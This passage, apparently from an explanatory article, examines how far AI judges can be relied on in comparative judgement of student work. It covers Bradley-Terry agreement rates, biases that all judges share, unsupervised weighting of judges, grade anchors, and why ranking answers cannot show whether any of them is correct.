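No More Marking argues in its guide for schools that such consistent agreement suggests the AI and the human judges are looking for similar qualities. The percentage alone doesn't show this, because agreement depends on how easy the pairs are to judge. By the Bradley-Terry formula, two independent judges who follow the same scale agree 61% of the time when the pieces in a pair are 1 unit apart and 91% of the time when they are 3 units apart. Suppose 70% of the pairs are so uneven that almost any sign of quality, such as spelling, is enough to identify the better piece. An AI judge that got those right and guessed on the rest would agree with people 85% of the time.

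The company told Schools Week that overall agreement is not conclusive and that the type of error matters. The rate of agreement on close pairs would be more informative, as would whether the AI tends to favour a certain kind of essay when it disagrees with people.

No More Marking recommends that AI make 90% of the judgements and people 10%, so people see each piece of writing twice. Two comparisons are far too few to correct a single piece's score, because a reliability of 0.70 takes at least ten. But across thousands of pieces, the human decisions can reveal a systematic bias, such as a preference for long essays.

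### Judges who share a bias

If comparative judgement works mainly because many people see each piece, asking one AI model many times is a poor substitute, since its preferences stay the same. Using several models helps only to the extent that their errors differ, and Hossain and colleagues found that AI graders make many of the same errors.

A bias that all judges share does not lower the reliability of the scale. Suppose essay A is 1 unit better than essay B, but every judge overrates B by 2 units because it is more polished. B then comes out 1 unit ahead and wins 73% of the comparisons. Collecting more comparisons makes the estimate of B's lead more precise but does not correct the bias.

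Human judges can have such biases too. Benton and Gallacher mention a study of videoed speaking tests in which the candidates' personality and looks influenced the judges. In their own data, they found that comparison did not reward long essays more than marking did.

Statistical methods can detect a judge that is erratic or often disagrees with the others. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, extended the Bradley-Terry model with a number for each AI judge that reflects how well it tells the pieces apart. Their method estimates this number and the ranking together from the comparisons alone, so it needs no human labels. It ranked texts more accurately than methods that average the judgements with equal weight for each judge.

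The estimates were closely related to how consistent each judge was. A judge is inconsistent if it prefers A to B and B to C, but C to A. A judge that always chooses the longer text is never inconsistent in this way, so if most of the panel preferred longer texts, the method could give that preference more weight. Detecting this would require outside evidence of quality, such as decisions by people who do not share the preference.

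### The best of several wrong answers

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so the scale has no point at which work becomes good enough or correct.

Schools and exam boards turn comparisons into grades by mixing in work whose grades they already know, such as scripts from an official grade boundary, and seeing where the new pieces fall in relation to it. These anchors work well for essays, but people first have to agree on their grades. Comparative judgement therefore needs exemplars to award grades, even though it starts without them.

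A ranking doesn't show whether any answer is correct, and this matters more for questions with one right answer than for open-ended work. Suppose judges compare three solutions to the sequence problem from the first section without an answer key. One gives 2020, the last of the starting terms. Another takes the plain average and gives 1010. The third uses the correct weighted sum but slips in the final division and gives 1374 instead of 1347. Good judges would reliably put the third solution first, and that ranking would be sensible even though all three answers are wrong.

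Comparative judgement ranks answers but does not show whether any of them is right. Including a correct solution among them would reveal this if the judges recognised it, but nobody has one for an unsolved question. Jones and Davies consider comparative judgement unhelpful where markers can score work objectively. Nobody can yet score answers to an unsolved question that way, but ranking them is no substitute for doing so.

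Even when one of the answers being compared is right, the judge still has to recognise it. In Krumdick and colleagues' pairs, GPT-4o often failed to recognise the right answer to questions it had got wrong itself.

An AI judge could still use comparisons to decide which of a hundred attempts at an open problem an expert should read first. The expert would then have to check whether the winning attempt is correct, because it may only be less wrong than the others.
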